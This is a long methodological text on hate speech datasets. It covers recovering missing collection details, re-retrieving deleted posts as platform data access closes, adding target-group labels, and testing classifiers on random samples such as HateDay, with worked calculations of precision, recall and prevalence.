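Users and reviewers can reduce dataset creators' incentive to leave out problems by treating missing information as a weakness. They could mark each item in the record as "no apparent problem", "known problem" or "no information". If one team reports that the most prolific author in its dataset wrote 30% of the hateful posts and another team doesn't report this figure, the second dataset might be better, but readers have no grounds to assume so.

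Documentation requirements that apply to everyone also help, because a team that reports an awkward number no longer competes with teams that can leave the entry blank. This works only if reviewers are willing to accept papers with openly reported flaws and send back those with only "More Information Needed" in an entry. Creators can also run the obvious checks and publish the results with the data. The Harlowbridge team, for instance, could report the share of hateful posts written by the dataset's ten most prolific posters, so that users learn about any imbalance before they train a classifier.

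## Recovering missing information in an existing dataset

People who need a hate speech dataset often have to use an old one whose creators may not have recorded how they chose the posts or whom the posts attack. Users can recover some of this information. The creators' own files are a sensible place to start because they are free to read and don't require a platform's permission.

### Reconstructing where the posts came from

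Suppose a copy of the first Harlowbridge dataset has only an ID, a text and a label for each of its 2,000 posts. The dataset's paper probably names the five subreddits, the month and at least some of the thirty search words. If the team also published the code that collected the posts, it should contain the complete list of search words and any filters that the paper leaves out.

Earlier releases of a dataset sometimes have columns that its creators later removed. Of the publicly available datasets that Yu and colleagues found, 62% were on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps old versions of files. Earlier releases can also explain why studies report different sizes for the same dataset. *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) compares studies that used Davidson and colleagues' data but report 24,802, 24,783 or 14,509 tweets. The third figure is so much smaller than the other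 two that it may come from an earlier release.

Creators may also answer questions, as Founta and colleagues did about the extra tweets in their published file. Specific questions are best, such as how many posts matched the search, because the creators may still have the answer in an old log file.

Some missing information can be recovered from the data itself. A user who has the list of search words can check which of them each post contains, unless someone has removed hashtags or punctuation from the text. A user can often recover dates too, because tweet IDs since late 2010 contain the time of posting. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304, dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives that time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. For example, a tweet with the ID 850,000,000,000,000,000 was posted on 6 April 2017. Reddit numbers its posts roughly in order, so a user can estimate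 a post's date from the dates of posts with nearby IDs.

| Missing fact | Where to look | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, period, search words | Paper, appendix, collection code | Good |
| Which search words a post contains | The post's text | Good, if nobody has altered the text |
| Date of each post | The post's ID | Good, if the release has IDs |
| Annotators' instructions and separate votes | Appendix, earlier releases, creators | Fair |
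| Author and subreddit of each post | Earlier releases, creators, the platform | Fair at best |
| How many posts matched the search | Creators' log files | Poor |
| Posts that moderators removed before collection | Nowhere, unless the platform or an archive kept them | Very poor |

The user should then test the reconstruction against the data. If the paper describes a pure keyword search but 5% of the posts contain none of the listed keywords, the keyword list is incomplete or the file includes posts from another source.

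### Collecting the posts again

If the creators cannot supply authors, subreddits or surrounding conversations, the user can try to look up the posts by ID. For releases that contain only IDs, this is also the only way to get the text.

Many posts will have disappeared. When Madukwe and colleagues looked up Founta and colleagues' 80,000 tweets in June 2020, they found 18,943, or 24%. They describe Waseem and Hovy's first batch of tweets as "completely degraded", although Arango and colleagues had retrieved 14,949 of them in late 2018.

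Deletions may not explain all of this. Madukwe and colleagues cite another 2020 study by Osho and colleagues that found about 69,000 of Founta and colleagues' tweets. Tweets rarely disappear that fast, so part of the difference may be technical, and it could be worth trying again with different software.

Madukwe and colleagues conclude that these losses affect the hateful class most, because its share of Founta and colleagues' data fell from 7.5% to 4% in the copy with 69,000 tweets. But the share of abusive tweets rose from 11% to 20%, which would mean that their number grew from 8,800 to 13,800. Deletion cannot cause such an increase, so the two sets of percentages probably come from different versions of the labels.

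Waseem and Hovy's data provide somewhat better evidence. Hateful tweets made up 31.7% of the dataset at publication but 26.5% of the copy that Yu and colleagues analysed. One person wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so suspending that person's account could remove nearly all of them.

Users can measure such losses from the labels in an ID-only release. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 Harlowbridge posts were hateful, and a user can still retrieve 160 of those and 1,280 of the 1,600 others. The hateful share has fallen from 20% to 11%. Giving each retrieved hateful post a weight of 2.5 (400 ÷ 160) and each other retrieved post a weight of 1.25 (1,600 ÷ 1,280) restores the original proportions. However, weighting can't recover the kinds of hate that moderators removed most thoroughly, such as threats.

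Before looking up IDs, users should check whether the creators have released the text elsewhere. For instance, Founta and colleagues' larger file of 100,000 tweets was released with its text as part of a research competition.

Sometimes the dataset itself is missing. When Yu and colleagues tried the links to 251 datasets in early 2022, 21 failed, and more have probably failed since. Madukwe and colleagues describe a dataset on a company's website whose address now redirects to a page without it. They recommend that creators use large institutional archives such as Dataverse, which are less likely to disappear than a personal page and can check who is asking for sensitive data.

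Researchers who start from the same file may end up with different posts. Of the 100,000 tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset, two teams in Madukwe and colleagues' comparison kept 99,603 and 75,023, and Rahman and colleagues kept 91,951. Some researchers remove duplicates, while others also drop a class, such as spam. Scores from these studies aren't directly comparable, and reproducing a score requires knowing which posts it covers. Either a list of the retained IDs or the clean-up code would provide that information.

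### Access to the platforms in late 2026

Looking up posts has become much harder since most of these datasets appeared. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Reddit was long the easiest large platform to study. Until 2023, researchers could search a copy of its posts through a service called Pushshift, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). The terms in Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* now allow only Reddit moderators to use the service, and only for moderation.

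Direct access is ending too. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, gives the timetable that Reddit announced in September 2026:

- 31 October 2026: Reddit stops accepting new requests for public access to its API, the interface through which programs download posts.
- 12 January 2027: it starts to cut off users who have not registered.
- March 2027: it closes public access for everyone else.

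After that, academics will need a paid agreement or a tool that runs on Reddit's developer platform, according to Rijo. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds*, instead describes all future access as paid. Reddit also has a programme for academics, Reddit for Researchers. An undated post by its partner OpenMined, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, describes a trial with dozens of researchers, which is few for a platform of Reddit's size.

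Researchers who do have access may not be able to share what they recover. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) concluded that Reddit's terms forbid sharing the content of posts, so other researchers must download it again. To protect users, the study also excluded posts from communities that had since become private, quarantined or banned. In hate speech research, that rule would remove many of the communities researchers most want to study.

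A few posts may survive in other collections. Queensland University of Technology keeps an archive called AusReddit. Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit* reports that it holds more than 131 million comments from 593 Australian subreddits. Researchers can search aggregate data up to January 2025 through a national language archive. These data could show how common a word was, but probably not who wrote a particular comment.

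Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to some data. One part covers data that is already public. Another lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. This data might include posts that a platform has removed but still stores.

This legal right has been difficult to use. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), which draws on a status report by the European Commission, describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms accept only projects that fit a narrow reading of "systemic risk", the kind of harm the law is meant to address. Others make researchers work inside a closed computer system, which might let them count the posts per author in an old dataset but not let them release a repaired version with the text.

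The United Kingdom is still planning its system. A taskforce of academics and other experts reported on 9 September 2026 that researchers face "significant barriers", according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. It recommends three routes:

- clearer legal guidance for scraping, which means copying public pages automatically;
- data donation, in which people give researchers their own data from a platform;
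- an independent body, set up by law, that approves researchers and manages access to platforms' data.

Only the last of these could recover many deleted posts, and Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, expects it to take time. Data donation is of little use for an old dataset because researchers would have to find and persuade the people who wrote the posts one by one. Scraping reaches only posts still online and carries legal risks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites the lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

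Users of most old datasets will probably have only the text and labels already in the file. Target labels are the most valuable missing information they can still add from the text alone.

### Adding target labels with a word list

The easiest way to add target labels is to search the hateful posts for words associated with each group. Yu and colleagues checked their word list, which covers eleven categories, on three posts per category. The category was right for 21 of the 33 posts (64%), although the paper gives the average precision as 68%. The list's recall is unknown.

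Both figures are necessary to estimate how often hate targets a group:

true share = share marked × precision ÷ recall

In 15 widely used datasets, the list marked 22% of hateful posts as attacks on gender. If 68% of those marks are right and the list misses nothing, the true share is 15%. If the list misses half of the attacks, it is 30%:

| Precision | True share if the list misses nothing | True share if it misses half |
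|---|---|---|
| 64% | 14% | 28% |
| 68% | 15% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% |

The last row is there because precision varies by category. Yu and colleagues found that the list worked well for common targets and poorly for age and body image, so its precision for gender may be above average. Three checked posts per category are too few to estimate the difference.

It is realistic to assume that a list misses half of the attacks. Annotators had labelled every hateful tweet in Waseem and Hovy's data as racist or sexist, so each should have a target, but Yu and colleagues found no target in 54% of these tweets using their list. For example, the list could not identify a target referred to only as "them".

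A word list is therefore suitable for finding posts to show annotators and for noticing that a dataset contains many attacks on an unexpected group, but it is a poor basis for ranking groups by how often people attack them.

### Trained classifiers, language models and new annotators

A classifier trained on another dataset's target labels can use the whole sentence instead of single words. It also adopts that dataset's categories, so it may put Muslims under religion or culture depending on the dataset, and it cannot name groups missing from its training data. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which presents a dataset labelled for both toxicity and target group, warns that the dataset is too small to have separate labels for some important subgroups.

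Overall accuracy can be misleading for these classifiers. In *ParsHate*, 76% of hateful tweets attack political targets. A program that labelled every hateful tweet "politics" would find all of these but miss the attacks on women. Before using a target classifier, a team should look for its precision and recall on each group, preferably measured on posts similar to the team's own.

Large language models need no training data, and a team can give them its own list of groups. How well they would name the right target is harder to predict, because the recent tests described here measured only whether models recognise hate. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, asked 17 models to sort 5,000 Bangla comments into types such as harassment, violence and "not hateful". They also gave each model an identity to assume, such as male or female. A dependable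 annotator should give a comment the same label under either identity, but many of the models did not. Their answers also changed with small differences in the instructions, and larger models were not reliably better.

The models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5, which are now well out of date, and Bangla is harder for most models than English. Newer models may label targets more consistently. The method is still useful because a team can ask a model the same question in two wordings and count how many target labels change.

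Having new annotators label the targets is slower but often affordable, because only the hateful posts need these labels. If each answer takes ten seconds, three people could each label all 5,355 hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's original data in about 45 hours of combined work. Annotators for *Measuring Hate Speech* agreed well on religion but only weakly on age, so some categories will need clearer rules than others.

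New annotators also lack information that was obvious when people wrote the posts. Someone reading "get rid of that lot" ten years later, without the surrounding conversation, may be unable to tell who it is about. The instructions should let annotators answer "unclear", since annotators forced to name a target would tend to pick whichever group comes to mind first.

### How reactions to group names distort comparisons

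Errors in target labels are most harmful when they affect one group more than another. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models, gives an extreme example. Perspective, a widely used program for scoring toxic comments, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

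A program with this fault can distort comparisons between groups. For example, if a dataset has 200 attacks on gay people and 200 on Muslims, and the program finds all 400 but also marks 300 harmless posts about gay people as attacks, it would count two and a half times as many attacks on gay people as on Muslims.

The labels would also distort a test of other classifiers. Classifier A finds 60% of the attacks on either group and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. Classifier B finds 60% of the attacks on Muslims but flags every post that mentions gay people:

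| | Measured recall, Muslims | Measured recall, gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 500 (27%) |
| Classifier B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |

Measured against the labels the program produced, classifier A seems to protect gay people poorly even though it treats both groups alike, while classifier B seems to protect them perfectly because it makes the same mistake as the program.

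Models can also react too weakly to a group's name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate speech classifiers. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they got right, was at least 95%. But changing only the group in a hateful sentence changed the models' answers for 0.9% to 10.5% of the sentence templates. If a labelling model misses attacks on one group, those attacks drop out of the group's test set, which then can't be used to check whether other classifiers miss them too.

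A good overall score therefore does not guarantee that a model's labels are fair to each group, and a team cannot assume that a score for one group will hold for another. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that eight language models had an average AUC of 0.69 on hate against LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 on hate against women, where guessing gives 0.5. Before labelling a whole dataset, a team can swap the group names in a few hundred posts and check whether the model's answers change to match the new names and otherwise stay the same.

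### Correcting the labels with a random check

A team can correct a program's totals, even if the program is biased, by having people check small random samples of both the posts it marked for a group and the posts it did not. Checking only the marked posts, as Yu and colleagues did, measures precision but not recall.

Suppose a program marks 500 of 2,000 hateful posts as attacks on Muslims:

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
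|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Posts checked by annotators | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks on Muslims among those checked | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Estimated attacks on Muslims | 450 | 225 | 675 |

The program's count of 500 is too low. The estimate is 675, with a 95% confidence interval of about 600 to 750. The program's precision is 0.90, and its recall is 450 ÷ 675, or 0.67.

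The team has to repeat the calculation for each group, but it can use the same 300 posts for several groups if it weights each post by its chance of being checked. It needs to check extra posts for rare groups. The correction applies only to totals and does not identify which of the 1,300 unchecked, unmarked posts attack Muslims, so a team that wants to measure a classifier's recall for each group should use the posts that people have labelled.

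### Repairing the posts and the hate labels

Adding information does not change which posts are in the dataset. If the tests for confounds show that a harmless word goes with the hateful label, the team can add random posts that contain the word. A rough guide to the number of harmless posts required is:

posts to add = (hateful posts with the word ÷ hateful share of the dataset) − all posts with the word

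In the Harlowbridge data, a fifth of all posts are hateful, but "parking" occurs in 50 posts, 40 of them hateful. To bring the hateful share of posts containing "parking" down to about a fifth, the team should add about 150 more posts that contain the word (40 ÷ 0.2 − 50). Annotators have to read these too, since a few may be hateful. The team should leave slurs out of this procedure unless it also wants examples of people quoting or reclaiming them.

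The new posts should come from the same platform and period as the old ones. If every added post is harmless and dates from 2026, a classifier can learn to treat recent names and events as signs that a post is harmless. As platforms close off access to their data, another dataset may be the best source. For instance, Founta and colleagues' mostly random tweets from 2017 could provide ordinary tweets about football for Waseem and Hovy's data, as long as the team relabels them under one definition.

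Limiting the number of posts per author is simple if the dataset has author codes. To avoid discarding posts, a team can instead give posts by authors over the limit less weight in training. With a limit of 50, each of 1,000 posts by the same person would count as 0.05 of a post. Neither method creates variety. In Waseem and Hovy's data, a limit of 250 would leave about 270 racist tweets, and one person would still have written all but 20 of them.

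To check the hate labels, the team can start with duplicates. Madukwe and colleagues cite a study that found identical tweets with opposite labels in Founta and colleagues' data. The team can find such conflicts by comparing the labels on duplicates, without reading any new posts. They should resolve these conflicts and remove the extra copies before splitting the data into training and test sets.

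The team can then have annotators relabel a random subset under a written definition, without showing them the old labels. If it samples separately from the posts labelled hateful and those labelled harmless, as in the check on target labels, it can estimate how many old hateful labels fit the definition and how many hateful posts the old annotators missed. With 200 posts from a class, an error rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the new labels differ widely from the old ones, the team should relabel the whole dataset or adopt the original definition, since correcting the subset isn't enough.

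Some repairs require an earlier version of the dataset. Madukwe and colleagues list several studies that merged hateful and offensive posts into one class, and nobody can separate the two again from the merged labels alone. A team that repairs a dataset should publish the repaired dataset as a new version and leave the original available, because other people's scores were calculated on the original.

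### Claims that each gap rules out

Some gaps will remain, but a dataset with gaps can still be useful for purposes that don't require the missing information. The table applies to gaps that nobody has filled.

| Missing or damaged information | Claim that it rules out | Possible use of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probabilities | "This share of posts on the platform is hateful" | Training, and comparing classifiers on these posts |
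| Search words | "The posts cover hate of every kind, with or without familiar words" | Looking for suspicious topic words in the data |
| Author codes | "The score holds for people the classifier has never seen" | Testing on another dataset with different authors |
| Source communities | "The classifier can tell hateful from harmless posts within a subreddit" | Measuring its score on the whole mixture |
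| Dates | "Hate increased over the period" | Describing the period as a whole |
| Target labels on hateful posts | "The classifier finds attacks on every group equally well" | Measuring recall for all groups together |
| Target labels on harmless posts | "The classifier doesn't wrongly flag one group's posts more often" | Measuring recall by group, if hateful posts have target labels |
| Human check of a program's target labels | "People attack this group more than that one" | Finding posts for annotators to read |
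| Definition and instructions | "Hateful means the same here as in another dataset" | Studying how these annotators used the label |
| Separate votes | "Annotators were sure of this label" | Using the merged label, with caution |
| Posts deleted since publication | "We reproduced the published score" | Comparing classifiers on the surviving posts |
| Clean-up steps | "Our classifier beats the published score" | Running both classifiers again on the same file |

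## Testing a classifier on representative posts and by target group

To show that a classifier works on a platform, researchers have to test it on a representative sample of the platform's posts. Most published scores come from datasets in which focused sampling has increased the share of hateful posts, and this increase alone raises a classifier's precision.

### How prevalence changes precision

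In the invented test on 1,000 posts, precision fell from 0.57 to 0.08 once hateful posts were as rare as on Twitter. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The false alarm rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and has a false alarm rate of 5%. On 10,000 posts, it would give these results:

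| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 0.8% | 64 | 496 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

The shares of 15% and 0.8% come from the earlier keyword example, before and after weighting. A team that tested on the unweighted data would expect three in four flagged posts to be hateful, but on the platform only about one in nine would be. To keep 74% precision on the platform, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%.

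This assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same on random posts, which they may not. The harmless posts in a keyword dataset all contain a listed word, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary posts. If the false alarm rate fell to 1% on random posts, precision at a prevalence of 0.8% would be 39%. But random posts also include hate without any listed word, which the classifier may miss. If recall fell to 40% as well, precision would be 24%. Only a test on random posts can show which of these figures is closest.

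Scores can be misleading in the same way as flags. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, adjusted the scores of its toxicity scorer, Perspective, using a set in which half the comments were toxic. If 90% of the comments with a certain score were toxic in such a set, only about 7% of those with the same score would be toxic on a platform where 0.8% of all comments are.

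### A random sample of one day's tweets

For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. They removed the retweets and took twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets each, 240,000 in all. Eight samples cover one language each: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian. The other four cover the United States, Kenya, Nigeria and India, where users tweet mostly in English.

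Another team had collected the tweets about ten minutes after people posted them, which left moderators little time to remove any. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, a follow-up on the same day's tweets. They searched the whole day for nine phrases that openly call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, and found 90 matches, of which only five were real calls for violence. That these five were still online suggests that Twitter removed little in the first ten minutes, though nobody knows how many such tweets it did remove. The other 85 matches show that even phrases this extreme are an unreliable sign of hate.

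The country samples are less representative than the language samples, because the researchers could identify a country for only about a quarter of users.

Three annotators read all 20,000 tweets in each sample. They first practised on batches of 100 posts from existing datasets until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. All three gave the same label to 93.4% of the random tweets, but they would often have agreed by chance because nearly all the tweets were harmless. The follow-up, on 540,000 tweets, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.50. Practising on datasets enriched with hate speech may therefore have made the task look easier than it was.

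The prevalence of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% but varied widely. India had the highest rate, which the paper reports as 1.7%, although its count of 430 hateful tweets works out to 2.2%. Kenya had the lowest, at 0.2%. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

### What the classifiers scored

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They compared these systems by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high if a classifier ranks most of the hateful posts above nearly all the non-hateful posts.

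The average score across all classifiers and samples was 9.4% on *HateDay*, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on the test sentences written for HateCheck. The *HateDay* average includes many weak classifiers. The best classifier in each sample averaged about 20%.

Much of the gap between the three averages comes from prevalence, the share of posts that are hateful. A program that scores posts at random has an average precision about equal to that share, which is 0.7% on *HateDay*, would be 25% on a dataset where a quarter of the posts are hateful, and would be nearly 70% on HateCheck, where about two thirds of the sentences are hateful. The averages therefore do not show that the classifiers were worse at telling hate from other posts on *HateDay*. This does not help moderators, who have to work with whatever prevalence their platform has.

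None of the best classifiers had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold. The highest F1 was 0.47, in India.

Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Other false alarms quoted hate speech, such as a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that the annotators could not confirm as hateful without the rest of the conversation.

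With random posts, a team can also estimate how much work a classifier would leave for moderators:

share of all posts flagged = recall × prevalence ÷ precision

If 0.8% of posts were hateful, the classifier in the first example would flag 5.6% of all posts. On *HateDay*, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would have required reviewing at least 10% of the day's tweets, or 5.1 million in English alone. Reviewing 1% would have caught between 20% and 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. An enriched dataset cannot provide such estimates unless its creators recorded the inclusion probabilities.

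### Political hate and the match between targets

Political groups were among the most common targets in *HateDay* and received 66% of the hate in the German sample. In eight of the twelve samples, political hate made up a much larger share of hate than it does in academic datasets. The best classifiers also missed it disproportionately. In ten samples, political targets were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1%.

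This finding depends on the definition of hate. For the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues used Twitter's rules, which protect groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender, but not political groups. Under these rules, only 706 of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages (0.29%) were hateful, and race, ethnicity or national origin was the most common type of target. A team whose definition excludes political groups therefore has no reason to add political hate to its training data.

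Tonneau and colleagues also asked whether classifiers do better where the targets covered by academic datasets match those of actual hate. For each sample, they used cosine similarity to compare the share of datasets that cover each target with the share of actual hate against it. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of shares have the same proportions and 0 if they have no target in common.

Suppose 60% of datasets cover race, 30% religion and 10% politics, while actual hate is 20% racial, 10% religious and 70% political. The similarity is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.68 × 0.73), or about 0.44. Each number in the divisor is the length of one list of shares, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

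The match correlated strongly with detection performance (r = 0.76), while the amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with it (r = −0.47). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets is crucial and may matter more than the amount of data.

The evidence for this is weak. With only twelve samples, the correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.93, and the interval for the correlation with the amount of data is −0.82 to 0.14. Five of the twelve samples are also wholly or mainly in English, and all of them come from one day on one platform.

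Average precision also tends to be higher where hate is more common, which may partly explain India's high score. Perspective was the best classifier in ten of the twelve samples, but Jigsaw trained it on a separate collection of 38 million records, so the targets covered by academic datasets can't directly explain how well it did. Perhaps political hate is harder to detect because it resembles ordinary political insults. Classifiers would then do worse wherever political hate is common, whatever their training data contained.

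One of the twelve scores is doubtful too. A classifier built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9% with a margin of only 1.3 points, which is implausibly small for about 60 hateful tweets. In the follow-up, the best score for Nigeria was 5%:

| Sample | Best average precision, *HateDay* | Best average precision, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| India | 42.9% ± 5.8 | 28% |
| French | 37.7% ± 6.0 | 31% |
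| Spanish | 34.1% ± 6.2 | 28% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% ± 1.3 | 5% |
| German | 19.3% ± 5.0 | 12% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% ± 6.9 | 21% |
| United States | 12.3% ± 3.4 | 7% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% ± 5.9 | 8% |
| Arabic | 10.2% ± 5.6 | 8% |
| English | 10.1% ± 3.5 | 11% |
| Kenya | 9.1% ± 6.1 | 10% |
| Turkish | 6.5% ± 3.8 | 2% |

The average score fell from 20% to 14% once political hate no longer counted, when it should have risen if political hate were the main obstacle. However, the lower prevalence would have reduced the average in any case. A better test would train the same classifier on several datasets of equal size with different mixes of targets, then score each version on the same random tweets.

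### Models from 2025 and 2026

The language models in *HateDay* had eight billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This put the models at a disadvantage because, with only four possible scores, they could not rank tweets as finely as the other classifiers.

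The follow-up includes GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. On random tweets, it had high recall but very low precision. However, its instructions defined hate more broadly than the annotators' did. They covered age, disability and caste, as well as "subtle or implicit negativity", whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks or incitement against fewer kinds of group. Some of its false alarms may therefore have been correct under the definition it received. It also answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. Newer models, or the same model with the annotators' definition, might do better.

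Classifiers still score much higher on curated test sets. *PersonaHate* (2026), which presents a way to generate training data, reports average F1 scores on four benchmarks of 77% to 81% for commercial services and 81% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The benchmarks are not random samples of a platform, so these scores are consistent with the poor results on random tweets.

Even classifiers with low precision can help moderators choose what to read. In the follow-up, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a moderator reading those tweets would find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

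Perspective had the best score in eleven of the twelve samples in the follow-up. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February.

Tests that used Perspective were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and Tonneau and colleagues have published the model scores for their tweets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones.

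For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that users can download and cite by exact version. They warn that OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service, which is the same weakness Perspective has.

### Recall and false alarms for each group

An overall score can hide large differences between target groups. In *ParsHate*, where most hateful tweets attack political targets, a version of Llama 3 identified political targets with an F1 of 0.89, but its F1 was close to zero for ethnicity and occupation. GPT-5 found more of the rare targets, often over 60% of them, but with low precision.

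To test a classifier by group, a team needs two measures:

- recall, the share of posts attacking the group that the classifier flags;
- the false alarm rate, the share of harmless posts mentioning the group that it flags.

A classifier with low recall on hate speech against Muslims leaves attacks on them online, and one with a high false alarm rate on harmless posts about Muslims may silence Muslims who write about their own lives. Measuring both rates requires target labels on harmless posts as well as hateful ones.

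Some researchers combine the two by calculating F1 for each group. *PersonaHate* uses the difference between the best and worst group's F1 as an "equity gap". But F1 depends on how many of the posts about a group are hateful. Take 1,000 invented posts about each of two groups:

| | Muslims | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
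| Precision | 94% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The classifier has the same error rates for both groups, yet the equity gap is 15 points.

AUC does not depend on prevalence, but it can hide differences between groups in how often a classifier flags harmless posts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports average AUCs across eight language models of 0.67 for hate against Christians, 0.59 against Muslims and 0.58 against Black people. Since AUC depends only on ranking, a classifier could raise the score of every post about Muslims by the same amount without changing its AUC for that group, but many more harmless posts about Muslims would exceed the threshold. A team should therefore compare false alarm rates across groups at the threshold it intends to use.

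### False alarms on words such as "gay"

The best-known false alarms of this kind come from Perspective. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that an early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" appeared far more often in toxic training comments than in others, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. This is the same kind of confound as "parking" in the Harlowbridge data, but here the errors affect people who name their own identity.

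Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless texts containing such words to the training data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the problem, which is rare for a commercial provider. But later studies found that Perspective still disproportionately flagged LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs.

Other classifiers have similar faults. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that commercial and academic classifiers gave texts higher hate scores merely for mentioning certain groups. They also tended to confuse hate with negative emotion, so they might flag an angry post condemning an attack on Muslims.

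A team can look for this fault by changing only the word for the group in a sentence. If "I had lunch with a gay friend" scores much higher than "I had lunch with a tall friend", the word "gay" has raised the score. This test isolates the cause, but to measure how many real users the fault affects, the team needs harmless posts by real people.

Such posts can also be scarce. If one tweet in 200 mentions gay people, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 100 that do. If the classifier wrongly flagged five of them, its actual false alarm rate for such tweets could be from about 2% to 11%. The team can easily search for more posts that mention the group, since it already knows which words to look for. However, the search would miss posts that refer to the group in other words.

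### How many hateful posts a test needs

Recall is harder to measure than the false alarm rate because hateful posts are rarer than harmless ones. Its approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of hateful posts]

The table shows the margin for a measured recall of 50%, where it is widest:

| Hateful tweets in *HateDay* | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All hate, Kenya | 31 | ±18 points |
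| All non-political hate, German | about 68 | ±12 points |
| Religious hate, India | about 176 | ±7 points |
| All hate, India | 430 | ±5 points |

With only 31 hateful tweets, a measured recall of 50% could mean a true recall anywhere from 32% to 68%. Differences between target groups in Kenya would be practically impossible to measure, because each group would have only a few tweets.

Estimating recall with a margin of ten points requires about 96 hateful posts. At Kenya's prevalence, finding that many would take a random sample of about 62,000 tweets, or 620,000 for a group that receives a tenth of the hate. Comparing recall between groups with the same margin requires even more posts. With 100 hateful posts for each of two groups and a recall near 50%, the margin for the difference is 14 points, so a team could easily mistake a chance difference for bias.

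These margins cover only the error from sampling posts at random. They do not account for annotators' mistakes or for how results might differ on another day or platform. For example, a news event could double the attacks on a group overnight and change their wording.

Random sampling alone would therefore require labelling too many posts for most tests by group. A team can add posts from a targeted search and weight them by inclusion probability. Without weights, the team can still use the extra posts to measure recall on attacks the search can find, but should report this separately from recall on random posts.

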